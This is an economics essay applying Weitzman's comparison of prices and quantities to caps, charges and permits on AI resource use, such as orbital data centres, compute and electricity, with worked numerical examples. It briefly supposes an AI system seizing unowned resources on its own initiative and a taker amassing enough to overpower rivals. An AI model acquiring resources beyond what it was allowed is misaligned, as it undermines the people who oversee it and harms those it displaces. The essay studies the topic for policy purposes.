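# Capping or charging AI resource use when its value is uncertain

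## Caps, charges and shares for resources that no one owns

An unowned resource is something useful that no one yet has an enforceable claim to. Examples are the ore in an asteroid and, for most purposes, room in orbit around the Earth. An artificial intelligence (AI) system may acquire such resources on its own initiative, or the firm or state that runs it may acquire them to keep it supplied with electricity and computing capacity. Whichever one acquires the resource is the taker. A rule-maker can govern the taking with any of three simple instruments. A cap is a fixed limit on the quantity taken. A charge is a fixed payment or penalty for each unit taken. A share is a fixed fraction of the proceeds, or of the resource itself, that the taker gives to others.

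Rule-makers usually have to choose between a cap and a charge before they know what the resource is worth or what harm its use will do. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out how to make that choice under uncertainty.

Caps, charges and shares have all appeared in decisions or proposals about AI. In November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, approved SpaceX's request to launch one million orbital data centres. The licence caps one company's use of orbit, but only loosely, because SpaceX proposed the number. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports that the Secure World Foundation and the American Astronomical Society have raised concerns about collisions, the effect of re-entering satellites on the atmosphere, and interference with astronomy.

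*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues for one kind of charge, a tax on each token (a fragment of text that a language model reads or writes), rather than a tax on each computing operation. If a more efficient model needed half the operations to write the same thousand tokens, the tax on operations would fall by half even though the model displaced the same amount of work. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an American bill that comes close to a share. The bill would seed a public wealth fund with a one-time, stock-based tax on large AI companies. Tokens and company stock have owners, and a resource without an owner is a harder case.

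### Why respect for boundaries leaves the question open

People expect one another to stay out of other people's homes and leave their property alone, and several researchers want to build a similar restraint into AI. An AI system that behaved this way might seem not to need caps, charges or shares. Much of this work starts from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022) defines a boundary as a layer of some kind that separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard or a national border. Critch also gives boundaries a role in bargaining. Two parties who fail to agree need somewhere safe to walk away to, which for many people is home. Without a protected fallback, neither side can say what a deal must offer to be worth accepting.

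Every item on Critch's list encloses somebody, and the formal version in Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* requires this. It divides the world into a system's interior, its boundary and the environment, and splits the boundary into an active part, through which the system acts, and a passive part, through which it perceives. Infiltration is the information that gets from the environment into the interior or the active part without passing through the passive part, measured as a conditional mutual information aggregated over time. The interior and the boundary must also together carry out a decision-making process that keeps the arrangement going. An asteroid has a surface, but it doesn't perceive or make decisions, so an AI system that hollowed one out would not be infiltrating anything under this definition.

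The gap extends to things that people need to stay alive. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, an internet forum post, suggests that much of an agent's safety comes from keeping its boundary intact. One reader asked whether destroying all of a person's food sources without touching their body would violate their boundary. Someone answered "Almost surely not" and conceded that an AI safety programme would therefore need separate goals such as clean water, food and a habitable atmosphere. Another participant thought it depended on whether the boundary included property rights. The questioner replied that the food belongs to a farmer anyway, so the person who goes hungry would have no claim. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, David Dalrymple ("davidad"), who leads a British-funded safety programme, agrees that clean air and clean water probably need a specification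 of their own.

Much is still at stake when no one owns a resource. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two fears about AI that people often conflate: that it will kill people and steal from them, and that it will outcompete them for unclaimed matter and energy. Carlsmith compares this competition to one country racing another to settle uninhabited territory, and denies that distant galaxies are "ours" in any meaningful sense. Yet Carlsmith would still consider it a catastrophic waste if a law-abiding group turned nearly all of those galaxies into paperclips. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company that grabbed unowned resources within the solar system could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority. Its rivals would lose a great deal even if no one crossed their borders.

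*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (Neyman, 2025) has the same gap. It describes a superhuman AI whose narrow job is to prevent invasions and large-scale catastrophes, but then has to add a separate duty to stop premature claims to space. Neyman explains why with an imaginary treaty of 1700 in which England gives the other powers all of Canada in return for the rest of the Milky Way. The signatories could not have known what they were giving up, and they had no authority to speak for people living now. Neyman admits to having no developed account of how regions of space should open to claims over time. As Critch's theory would predict, a commenter on the proposal finds it hard to specify what each state would fall back on if talks over unclaimed resources failed, whereas on Earth existing property rights and a ban on war provide that fallback.

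One option is to declare that humanity owns such resources jointly, so that taking them would cross a boundary. However, *Is space a Global Common?* (Martinez and Johnson, 2026) describes declining international acceptance of the idea that space is a commons. Joint owners would also have to decide how much to release and on what terms.

### Inside the agent or in the law

Designers can build a rule on taking into an AI agent, either as a hard limit or as a penalty in its objective. Legislatures and treaty negotiators can instead put the rule into law that binds the firms and states running such agents. A built-in rule applies wherever the agent operates, including places where no government has authority, but it restrains only that agent, and an unrestrained rival can take whatever it leaves. A legal charge moves money from the taker to a treasury, whereas a built-in penalty lowers the agent's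 score without paying anyone.

A law can bind every user in its jurisdiction, but the resource may lie outside it. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, presents the SpaceX plan as a way around the physical and regulatory limits on data centres on the ground. An essay in The Space Review objects that the shortage driving the move is American, while the orbital environment is not American territory. The essay also mentions a bill, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in March 2026, that would cap additions at zero by halting construction of new AI data centres until strong national safeguards exist. Without a matching rule for orbit, such a cap on the ground would strengthen the incentive to build in orbit.

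International rules could close some of that gap. *How to Make the Future Better* lists possible rules on the number of objects sent into orbit, the use of resources elsewhere in the solar system, and the use of resources beyond it. States could agree to such rules now but have them take effect only when, say, the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's economy.

### A cap and a charge with full information

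Marginal value is what one more unit is worth to the taker, after subtracting the cost of getting it. It falls as the taker takes more, because a sensible taker uses its best opportunities first. Marginal harm is what everyone else loses when the taker takes one more unit, including their own uses of the resource. It tends to rise as more is taken. For example, an extra satellite threatens more neighbours in a crowded band of orbit than in an empty one.

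The numbers that follow are an illustration and describe no actual resource. Let q be the number of units taken, and measure value and harm in dollars:

marginal value = 100 − q

marginal harm = 20 + 3q

Marginal value falls with slope b = 1 and marginal harm rises with slope d = 3. The best quantity is where the two are equal. Setting 100 − q = 20 + 3q gives 80 = 4q, so q = 20, where marginal value and marginal harm are both $80. Another unit is worth more to the taker than the harm it does to others until q reaches 20, and less after that. Over the 20 units, the taker gains $1,800 and others lose $1,000, a net gain of $800. Without any rule, the taker would continue until another unit was worth nothing to it, at q = 100. It would then gain $5,000 and impose $17,000 of harm.

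A cap of 20 produces the best quantity directly, since the taker wants more than 20 units and uses its whole allowance. A charge of $80 produces it indirectly. The taker buys every unit worth more than $80 to it and stops at the twentieth. The quantity is the same, and so is the net gain of $800. What differs is who holds the money: under the cap the taker keeps the full $1,800, while under the charge it pays $1,600 and keeps $200. A rule-maker who cares about distribution may already have a preference on that ground, but the payment is a transfer and leaves the total unchanged. (A share works differently again, because the amount owed depends on the proceeds and not on the number of units.)

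Weitzman states the result for a planner who wants something produced, such as clean air. It also applies here if each unit that the taker leaves alone counts as the product. The taker loses the value of that unit, and everyone else avoids the harm from its use. With complete knowledge, Weitzman writes, there is "a formal identity between the use of prices and quantities as planning instruments." He attaches a condition about the shape of the curves, which could matter for AI. If each unit made the next one more valuable, as might happen with a network of data centres that becomes more useful as it grows, there might be no charge that would hold the taker at 20. It would take either nothing or as much as it could get, and only the cap would work.

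Where the condition does hold, any advantage of one instrument over the other must come from inadequate information or uncertainty. Weitzman observed that the average Western economist has a vague preference for prices, while non-economists lean towards direct limits on quantity. He thought that economic theory gave little support to a general preference for either. He argued that a planner needs exactly the same information to set the right price as to set the right quantity, contrary to the common argument that prices require less. In the example, finding the $80 price requires the same two curves that give the quantity of 20. He also pointed out that private companies almost never use internal prices to run their departments, though he conceded that this comparison was not strictly conclusive.

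His clearest example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply the planes is inefficient, because some could do it more cheaply than others. Offering a price for flights would avoid that waste, but too few planes might be supplied, and people would die. Practical matters can also decide the choice between a cap and a charge. If inspectors can tell whether someone has exceeded a limit but cannot measure how much they take, a charge is at a serious disadvantage.

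### Three things the rule-maker may not know

When a resource's value is uncertain, a cap and a charge can lead to different results. A cap fixes the quantity taken, whatever the last unit turns out to be worth, while a charge leaves the quantity open and gives takers a reason to stop once another unit is worth less to them than the charge. Neither is likely to prove exactly right, and which comes closer depends on what the rule-maker did not know. A resource's value can be "poorly known" in three ways.

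The rule-maker may not know what the resource is worth to the taker. SpaceX must have its first unit in orbit by November 2033 and the whole constellation by November 2040, according to *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026). The regulator has therefore approved the number of units possibly up to 14 years before there is any evidence of what a full constellation earns. A value shock is an unexpected rise or fall in marginal value. The taker usually learns of it before the rule-maker does, and under a charge it responds by taking more or less. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of the charge depends on this response.

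Ignorance about harm to others has a different effect, because the taker does not respond to it. Suppose re-entering satellites damage the atmosphere more than anyone expected. A firm paying $80 a unit has no new reason to take fewer, and a firm under a cap of 20 still takes 20, so both rules miss the best level of use by the same amount. The loss can be enormous, but Weitzman finds that, to a close approximation, uncertainty about harm does not affect which rule is better, provided it is independent of the uncertainty about value.

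The remaining unknown is the size of the stock. A fisheries regulator may know what a tonne of fish earns but have only a rough idea of how many fish are in the sea. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) report that Weitzman, in 2002, called this "ecological uncertainty", as distinct from economic uncertainty about profits. He found that taxes did better than quotas when the only uncertainty was ecological, but that the results were mixed when profits were uncertain, as in his 1974 paper.

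## Calculating whether a charge beats a cap

In the example with full information, a cap of 20 units and a charge of $80 did equally well. To find out when they differ, suppose that a value shock u moves the taker's whole marginal value line up or down. The shock is zero on average, and its variance σ² is the average of its square. The rule-maker knows the variance but has to set the rule before learning u. The taker learns u first and then decides how much to take. For any slopes b and d, the two lines are:

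marginal value = 100 + u − bq

marginal harm = 20 + dq

The rule-maker wants to maximize expected welfare, which is the taker's value minus everyone else's harm, averaged over the possible shocks. Any payment from the taker to a treasury cancels out, as before.

### Deriving the formula

The best cap, Q, is the quantity at which expected marginal value equals expected marginal harm. Setting 100 − bQ = 20 + dQ gives Q = 80/(b + d). The best charge, p, is the expected marginal value at Q, so p = 100 − bQ. Any other charge would move the average quantity away from Q, and expected welfare would fall by (b + d)/2 times the square of the gap.

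Under the cap the taker takes Q whatever the shock. Under the charge it stops where another unit is worth exactly p:

100 + u − bq = p, so q = Q + u/b

The quantity therefore responds more to a shock when the marginal value line is flatter. A $10 shock moves the quantity by 10 units if b = 1 and by 100 units if b = 0.1.

Now take a positive shock. Under the charge the taker takes u/b more units than it would under the cap. The first of these extra units is worth p + u to the taker and the last is worth p, so their average value is p + u/2. Harm starts at p and climbs to p + du/b, so the average harm is p + du/(2b). Multiplying the number of extra units by the difference between the two averages gives the gain from using the charge:

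(u/b) × (u/2 − du/(2b)) = u²(b − d)/(2b²)

A negative shock leads to the same expression. The taker then leaves some units alone, which loses some value and avoids some harm, and both are below p on average. Averaging over all shocks turns u² into σ², which gives the advantage of the charge:

Δ = σ²(b − d)/(2b²)

If marginal value is steeper than marginal harm (b > d), Δ is positive and the charge is better. If marginal harm is steeper, the cap is better. Δ equals σ²/(2b) minus σ²d/(2b²). The first term is the gain from letting the taker use more when the resource is worth more and less when it is worth less. The second is the extra harm to everyone else when use varies. Variation adds harm because harm rises at an increasing rate, so ten extra units in a good year do more damage than ten fewer units prevent in a bad one.

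In Weitzman's notation, a unit left alone is the product, with cost C to the taker and benefit B to everyone else. C″, the slope of marginal cost, is then b. B″, the slope of marginal benefit, is −d, since each additional unit left alone avoids less harm than the one before. Weitzman's own version is:

Δ = σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″)

Substituting −d and b gives the formula above. (Readers who go on to Weitzman's later papers should watch the letters. In 2018 Weitzman used b for the slope of marginal benefit, which is d here, and c for the slope of marginal cost, which is b here.)

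Adar and Griffin obtained the same expression for pollution taxes and standards in *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments* (1976), two years after Weitzman and without citing him. They credit the economist Abba Lerner with recognising in 1971 that the relative slopes should matter.

### Two worked cases

These numbers are again illustrative. Let b = 1, and let the value shock be +10 or −10 with equal probability, so σ² = 100. If harm is steep (d = 3), the best cap is 20 and the best charge is $80. If harm is gentle (d = 0.25), the best cap is 64 and the best charge is $36.

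If the rule-maker could see the shock before setting the rule, the quantity would be Q + u/(b + d). The table compares this ideal quantity with the quantity under each rule. The loss is how much lower welfare is under the rule than at the ideal quantity, and it equals (b + d)/2 times the square of the difference between the two quantities.

| Harm | Value shock | Ideal quantity | Quantity under the charge | Quantity under the cap | Loss under the charge | Loss under the cap |
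|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep (d = 3) | +10 | 22.5 | 30 | 20 | $112.50 | $12.50 |
| Steep (d = 3) | −10 | 17.5 | 10 | 20 | $112.50 | $12.50 |
| Gentle (d = 0.25) | +10 | 72 | 74 | 64 | $2.50 | $40 |
| Gentle (d = 0.25) | −10 | 56 | 54 | 64 | $2.50 | $40 |

When harm is steep, each extra unit does $3 more harm than the last, so good news about value justifies only 2.5 more units. A taker who pays a flat $80 per unit has no reason to consider this rising harm and takes 10 more, which is 7.5 too many. The cap is too tight by only 2.5 units, so Δ = 12.5 − 112.5 = −100. Expected welfare is $800 under the cap and $700 under the charge.

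With gentle harm, the same good news justifies using 8 more units. Under the charge, the taker again takes 10 more, which is only 2 too many, while under the cap, use stays 8 units too low. Δ is now 40 − 2.5 = +37.5, and expected welfare is $2,597.50 under the charge and $2,560 under the cap. Choosing the wrong rule loses an eighth of the available welfare when harm is steep, but only about 1.5% when it is gentle.

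### How the slopes change the answer

The variance σ² affects how much the choice matters but not which rule is better. If the shocks doubled to +20 and −20, both values of Δ would quadruple but keep their signs.

The slope of marginal value has a less straightforward effect. If it is very steep, the taker hardly responds to the charge, and the two rules give almost the same quantity. Weitzman's example is a producer working at fixed capacity, and a company that already launches every rocket it has would be in a similar position. If marginal value is nearly flat, a small error in the charge produces a very large error in the quantity. For example, an AI developer that could run any number of copies of an equally profitable program would take everything at a charge slightly below its profit per unit and nothing at a charge slightly above it.

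This makes the charge the riskier choice. With the slope of harm held at d = 0.25, lowering b from 1 raises Δ from 37.5 to its maximum of 50 at b = 0.5. Δ then falls to zero at b = 0.25 and to −750 at b = 0.1. For a given slope of harm, the charge's advantage can never exceed σ²/(8d), but its disadvantage has no limit. Weitzman similarly concludes from the formula that prices can go disastrously wrong in many more circumstances than quantities can. This asymmetry matters more when the slopes themselves are uncertain.

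Harm is steep wherever a little more use crosses a threshold. Weitzman gives the example of the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. He also describes a shortage of specialised ball bearings in a large industrial organisation, where the loss far exceeds the value of the missing bearings because the machines and materials that need them stand idle. Harm is flat if the people who lose the resource can buy as much of it as they like elsewhere at a fixed price. It probably also flattens over time as they find substitutes. A city that lost part of its electricity supply to a data centre might therefore face steep harm this winter and much flatter harm in ten years.

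### When value and harm move together

Like Weitzman, Adar and Griffin conclude that uncertainty about harm alone does not change the choice between a charge and a cap, because the taker does not respond to that uncertainty. Let v be a harm shock that averages zero, so that marginal harm is 20 + v + dq.

If both value and harm are uncertain, the charge brings u/b extra units, and each of them does v more harm than expected. The unexpected extra harm is uv/b. Its average is cov/b, where cov is the covariance of the two shocks, the average of u times v. The full formula is then:

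Δ = σ²(b − d)/(2b²) − cov/b

If the shocks are independent, the covariance is zero and uncertainty about harm doesn't affect the comparison. If harm tends to be high when value is high, the covariance is positive, which favors the cap. Under a charge, the taker would take more just when each unit does more harm to others. An AI boom could have this effect on electricity or computing capacity, since it would make the resource worth more both to the taker and to the firms that have to go without. A new satellite design that was both more profitable and less likely to leave debris would favor the charge, because the taker would expand when expansion did less harm.

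In the gentle-harm case, Δ = 37.5 − cov, so the cap is better if the covariance is above 37.5. If harm shocks are also +10 or −10, a correlation above 0.375 between the two shocks is enough, which means they have the same sign more than about 69% of the time. In the steep-harm case, the charge is better only if the covariance is below −100. Harm shocks of the same size cannot achieve this. Even if they were always the opposite of the value shocks, the covariance would be exactly −100 and the two rules would tie.

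Weitzman put the covariance term in a footnote in 1974. Stavins (1996) devoted a paper to it, *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, still considered zero covariance an especially relevant simplification for climate change. That may not hold for resources where the taker and the people it displaces are in the same business, because one change in the market then moves both curves.

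### Many takers

A charge has another advantage when there are several takers. With separate fixed limits, each taker uses its allowance even if another could do far more with it. A uniform charge makes every taker stop at the same marginal value, so the units go to those who value them most. Weitzman describes this as screening out high-cost producers.

Two firms, each with marginal value 100 − 2q before any shock, together behave like the single taker with b = 1 in the steep-harm example. The best rules are then a limit of 10 units each or a charge of $80. If a shock raises one firm's marginal value by $10 and lowers the other's by $10, they take 15 and 5 units under the charge. The total is still 20, so harm is unchanged. Under the limits, each firm takes 10 units, although the tenth is worth $90 to one and only $70 to the other. Moving five units to the firm with the higher value would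 gain it $425 and cost the other $375, so the limits lose $50 of value.

If both firms have the same shock, the charge can't improve how use is divided between them, and it is $100 worse than the limits, as it was with one taker. When the shocks are independent, the two situations are equally likely and Δ is −25.

Weitzman's general result covers n similar takers whose shocks each have variance σ² and have correlation ρ with one another. In the terms used here, with b as the slope of their combined marginal value, it is:

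Δ = σ²/(2b) − (dσ²/(2b²)) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As the number of takers n rises, the gain from letting each one respond to its own shock stays the same, but the loss from an unpredictable total shrinks because independent shocks partly cancel. With steep harm and ρ = 0, Δ rises from −100 for one taker to −25 for two, zero for three and +35 for ten, so the charge is worse than the cap with one or two takers and better with ten.

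Adding takers helps the charge only if they differ from one another. If ρ = 1, they all move together and Δ stays at −100 however many there are. In this example, the charge can beat separate limits only if ρ is below b/d, which is one third. Weitzman expects ρ to be close to 1 when producers are alike and use similar technology, so ten AI companies that train similar models on similar chips for the same customers may count for little more than one company in this calculation.

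### How tradable permits sort the takers under a cap

A tradable permit gives its holder the right to take one unit, and the holder may sell the permit. The rule-maker fixes the number of permits, and the takers decide among themselves who uses them. Weitzman credits the idea to the economist J. H. Dales, who proposed a market in pollution rights in 1968. In *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), Bornstein and Bedi propose a version for AI computation.

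In the two-firm example, suppose each firm starts with 10 permits. When their shocks are opposite, the firm with the higher value buys five permits from the other at $80 each, so they end up with 15 and 5 units, as under the charge. When both have a shock of +10, neither wants to sell at a price the other will pay. The permit price rises to $90 and the total stays at 20. Averaged over all combinations of independent shocks, expected welfare is $825 with permits, $800 with separate limits and $775 with the charge.

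Permits therefore remove an advantage that the charge had over separate limits, but the choice between fixing the price and fixing the total remains. Weitzman points out that trading effectively combines the firms into one producer, so the single-producer comparison applies again. The relevant variance is now that of the firms' combined shock, which is 50. With steep harm, the charge is worse than permits by 50 × 2/2 = $50. With gentle harm, it is better by 50 × 0.75/2 = $18.75.

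Permits also require the rule-maker to know less. Adar and Griffin note that an agency must know each firm's expected costs to set efficient separate limits, while a permit auction reveals that information much more cheaply. They see a possible drawback in that the permit price moves, and cautious firms may spend money protecting themselves from it, for example by installing flexible equipment that costs more to run. In most cases, they expect this problem to be small compared with the need for information under separate limits.

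When permits can be traded, the calculation assumes that their price is competitive, but two firms bargaining with each other may not reach such a price. It also assumes that a unit does the same harm whoever takes it. If one firm wants to put a satellite into a crowded band of orbit and another into an empty one, letting them trade permits one for one could raise total harm without breaking the cap. A uniform charge has the same weakness.

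The choice can differ between resources. Weitzman imagines a planner who manages fishing in a large lake and in a small, prolific pond. The cost of catching each additional fish is nearly constant in the lake, but in the pond it rises more steeply than the benefit falls, so the planner should set a quota for the lake and a price for the pond. If the cost shocks are unrelated, the planner can apply the single-producer formula to each separately. By the same reasoning, a government could cap satellites and charge for electricity.

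### What the formula assumes

**Straight lines and modest shocks.** Weitzman assumes that uncertainty about marginal cost is small enough for straight lines to describe the curves near the best quantity. A sudden threshold inside the range of likely quantities violates this assumption, and so does a very large shock. If the shock is −40 in the steep-harm case, the two rules are equally good, although the formula makes the charge $1,600 worse than the cap. The taker facing an $80 charge takes nothing, because it can't take less than zero, so the charge produces neither harm nor value. Under the cap, expected harm and value are $1,000 each and cancel out. A cap also differs slightly from the quantity order in Weitzman's model, because a taker may leave part of its allowance unused if the resource turns out to be nearly worthless, while a producer under orders must deliver the full amount. Both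 complications matter for AI, where the value of a resource could easily change by more than a few per cent.

The shock must also move the whole marginal value line up or down by the same amount. An advance in AI might instead double the value of every unit. Adar and Griffin analyze this kind of multiplying shock. The best charge is then no longer simply the expected marginal value at the best cap, and the choice between a charge and a cap depends on the whole distribution of shocks. They suggest trying several distributions to see whether the choice changes.

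**One fixed signal.** The rule-maker announces a single price or a single quantity. Weitzman writes that it would ideally announce a schedule with a different price or quantity for each possible state of the world, which would remove the difference between caps and charges. He rules this out because such a schedule would be expensive to write and hard to understand, and because often only the producer would know which state had occurred. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities: Robust Regulation*, considers Weitzman's approach most natural where the regulator has plenty of information but few instruments. Kang also cites Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's objection that a sufficiently rich price schedule can do better than either simple rule.

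The comparison assumes that the rule stays in place while the taker learns and responds. Weitzman says the comparison would be irrelevant if planners could adjust continually and producers responded at once. In 2018 he had in mind perhaps five to ten years between revisions, less than the 14 years SpaceX has to complete its orbital data centres.

Even without a revision, permits that firms can save or borrow allow some adjustment over time. Weitzman's 2018 paper finds that such permits are never the best option in a two-period model, because either a fixed price or a fixed quantity in each period does better. In the gentle-harm case with independent shocks, the formulas give a total gain over fixed caps, across both periods, of $37.50 for flexible permits and $75 for a charge. Flexible permits let firms move use to the period when it is more valuable, but they don't let total use rise when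 it is more valuable than expected in both periods.

Policy updates can overturn this ranking. Pizer and Prest (2016), in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, study a government that updates the quantity while firms trade permits across time. Firms anticipate the updates, so today's permit price equals the price they expect later, and a well-chosen series of updates achieves the ideal result in every period. A charge that stays fixed until the next update can't do this, and is never preferred. This result depends on the government updating the policy to maximise net benefits. If political "noise" drives some updates, a charge can be better.

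Weitzman's formula assumes **full compliance**, meaning that the rule-maker can measure what each taker takes, and every taker obeys the cap or pays the full charge. Montero (1999), in *Prices vs. quantities with incomplete enforcement*, relaxes this assumption. A rule-maker who knows the curves and allows for imperfect enforcement can do equally well with a cap or a charge, but when the curves are uncertain, imperfect enforcement favours the cap. If the two slopes are equal, Weitzman's formula gives a tie, but Montero finds that the cap is always better when enforcement is imperfect.

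## Estimating the slopes for AI resource use

To use the formula, a rule-maker needs the slope of marginal value (b), the slope of marginal harm (d) and the covariance of their shocks. Nobody publishes these numbers, so the rule-maker has to infer them from data such as prices and sales.

Economists usually report responses as percentages. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. Let ε be the elasticity with respect to the charge, and let η be the percentage by which marginal harm rises when the taker takes 1% more. Marginal value and marginal harm are equal at the best quantity, and it follows that:

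d/b = ε × η

If the shocks are independent, the charge is better than the cap when ε × η is below 1. In the gentle-harm example, where the best charge is $36 and the best cap is 64 units, ε is about 0.56 and η is about 0.44, so the product is about 0.25. In the steep-harm example, the product is 4 × 0.75 = 3.

Published elasticities need correcting before use because they measure the response to the full price a buyer pays, not the charge alone. If the charge were a tenth of the full price of a unit, a 1% rise in the charge would raise the full price by only 0.1%, so ε would be a tenth of the published figure.

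### What more compute is worth

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Token sales provide the closest thing to a measurement of its value slope. *State of AI* (2026) examines 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and finds that overall demand is inelastic, meaning that usage changes by a smaller percentage than price. Companies pay high prices for critical work because the cost is tiny compared with the value of the result. For example, code that saves a developer an hour is worth far more than a few dollars of tokens. Hobbyists care much more about cost and switch to cheaper models.

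Inelastic demand implies a steep marginal value line, which favours a charge. But these usage data are only a rough guide to b. Expensive models tend to be better, so heavy use of them may reflect their quality more than their buyers' indifference to price. Switching between models causes an error in the other direction. A hobbyist can escape one model's high price by switching to another, but a charge on all compute would raise the price of both.

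*AI Token Futures Market* (2026) sorts buyers into four tiers. Independent developers respond most to price, followed by consumer chatbots and then business software. Uses that need constant real-time answers, such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, respond least. The paper predicts that total demand will become less elastic as business and real-time uses grow. If so, b would rise over time and a charge would become less risky.

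All this applies to the market as a whole. A single developer faces a flatter line because it can sell more by winning customers from rivals, without much effect on the market price. A charge that kept the industry's total resource use fairly steady could therefore still cause large swings in one company's use.

Training compute raises earnings indirectly, by improving the model, so the slope depends on how much compute improves quality and how much quality raises earnings. Scaling laws, which are empirical formulas relating a model's quality to its size and training data, cover only the first effect. For the second, *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) proposes a demand function in which the price of a token falls with the number sold and rises with the model's quality. A parameter γ controls how quickly the returns to quality diminish, and at γ = −1 they don't diminish at all.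 The paper assumes these properties, so its model can show what follows from a given γ but not which γ is right.

Better algorithms also change the slope. Suppose buyers will pay 100 − t dollars for the last of t tokens, and a unit of compute produces one token. The marginal value of compute is then 100 − q dollars, where q is the number of units used. If a new algorithm gets two tokens from each unit, marginal value becomes 2 × (100 − 2q) = 200 − 4q. The line starts twice as high and falls four times as steeply. The tenth unit is worth $160 instead of $90, but the fortieth is worth $40 instead of $60, because buyers already have most of the tokens they want. In general, greater efficiency raises the marginal value of compute if demand for tokens is elastic and lowers it if demand is inelastic.

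The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons described the elastic case for coal, where more efficient engines led to greater total use. *State of AI* reports some evidence of a Jevons effect in AI, since very cheap, fast models led people to use them for far more tasks and consume more tokens in total. But total compute doesn't necessarily rise with token use. If each token takes half as much compute, total compute rises only if the number of tokens more than doubles.

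A rule-maker who can't predict such changes is uncertain about the slope as well as the height of the line. Weitzman treats this in a footnote. Suppose the taker's response to a $1 change in price is 1/b on average but varies around that average, with a variance of s² relative to the square of the average. If this variation is independent of the value shock, then:

Δ = σ²/(2b) − dσ²(1 + s²)/(2b²)

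Uncertainty about the response therefore weakens the case for a charge. The effect is small in the gentle-harm case. If the response is equally likely to be half or one and a half times what the rule-maker expects, Δ falls from 37.5 to about 34.4.

In *Taxes and Quotas for a Stock Pollutant with Multiplicative Uncertainty*, Hoel and Karp find that taxes have a much greater advantage when the uncertainty about greenhouse gas abatement concerns the slope of costs than when it concerns their level. This seems to contradict Weitzman's result, but the two need not conflict. Weitzman's extra term is proportional to the slope of harm, which is tiny for greenhouse gases, and Hoel and Karp's slope uncertainty replaces uncertainty about the level instead of adding to it.

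### Takers who never have enough

For some takers, the last unit is worth almost as much as the first, so b is close to zero. Examples are the developer who can run unlimited, equally profitable copies of a program, and Carlsmith's paperclip makers, who can make as many paperclips from the thousandth galaxy as from the first.

With d held at 0.25, as before, Δ falls from +37.5 to −750 when b falls from 1 to 0.1. The best cap is then about 229 units and the best charge about $77. A $10 shock should change the quantity by about 29 units, but under the charge it changes by 100, so the taker ends up with about 329 or 129 units. The taker compares the value of each unit with the charge, and since nearly all the units have nearly the same value, a small shock moves many of them above or below the charge at once.

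The rule-maker's own mistakes have the same effect. If the charge is $5 too low, the taker takes 5 extra units when b = 1 and 50 extra units when b = 0.1. The expected loss from the mistake rises from about $16 to about $438. A cap doesn't amplify errors this way, because a cap set 5 units too high leads the taker to take only 5 extra units.

At b = 0.01, the charge does little more than determine whether the taker takes any units at all. At the best charge, about $107, the taker takes 346 units after good news and none after bad news. Expected welfare is then about $7,800, compared with $12,300 under the best cap.

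In practice, bottlenecks prevent most takers from expanding without limit. Weitzman considers a producer whose marginal cost is flat over some ranges and jumps between them, so that a price is dangerous on the flat stretches but not at the jumps. A data centre that uses all of its grid connection is at a jump, so a small change in an electricity charge would not change its consumption. Given several years, its owner could build another data centre, which would put the company on a flat stretch. Estimating b from one year's response to prices would therefore give too high a figure for a rule meant to last ten years.

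### Smooth harms and thresholds

Electricity is a fairly smooth case. Grid operators generally use the cheapest available power stations first, so each extra megawatt-hour costs slightly more to supply than the last. The slope of that supply curve gives a first estimate of d. The rise in electricity bills exaggerates the harm, because some of the extra money households pay goes to the owners of power stations, who also count as "everyone else". The harm consists of the extra fuel, equipment and pollution, plus whatever people give up when they use less electricity. Local water use can be similar while the source has plenty to spare. If a data centre draws more, its neighbours first give up watering lawns and only later give up things they value more.

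Other harms arise suddenly at some threshold. A site may run out of ore. A slightly larger training run may produce a model that can help design a weapon when its predecessor could not. A state may gather enough resources to overpower its rivals. Weitzman's examples include the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's offence, and he thinks it is unwise to "fool around" with prices near such thresholds.

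Whether a risk of catastrophe calls for a cap depends on how well people know where the catastrophe begins. For example, let marginal value be 100 + u − q, where the shock u is +10 or −10 as before. Taking more than a threshold amount does $10,000 of harm, and there is no other harm.

Suppose first that the rule-maker knows the threshold is 50 units. A cap of 50 avoids the catastrophe and gives expected welfare of $3,750. A charge must be $60 to be equally safe, so that the taker stops at 50 after good news. At that charge, it takes only 30 after bad news. Expected welfare under the charge is $3,250, so Δ = −500.

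Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200. Each extra unit has a 1 in 200 chance of crossing it, and so adds $50 of expected harm. Expected marginal harm is therefore flat, and d = 0. The best cap is again 50, but it now carries a one-in-four chance of catastrophe, and expected welfare is $1,250. A charge of $50 leads to 60 or 40 units and expected welfare of $1,300, so Δ = +50 and the charge is now better, even though the catastrophe is as large as before.

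In general, expected marginal harm at a given quantity equals the size of the catastrophe times the probability density of the threshold there, which is the chance per unit that the threshold lies at that quantity. The value of d depends on how fast this density rises. If the density peaks at 100 and falls in a straight line to zero at 0 and 200, expected marginal harm is q dollars for the first 100 units, so d = 1 and the two rules tie. If the rule-maker knows that the threshold is between 50 and 60, expected marginal harm jumps from zero to $1,000 at 50 units, and a cap of 50 is again the right choice.

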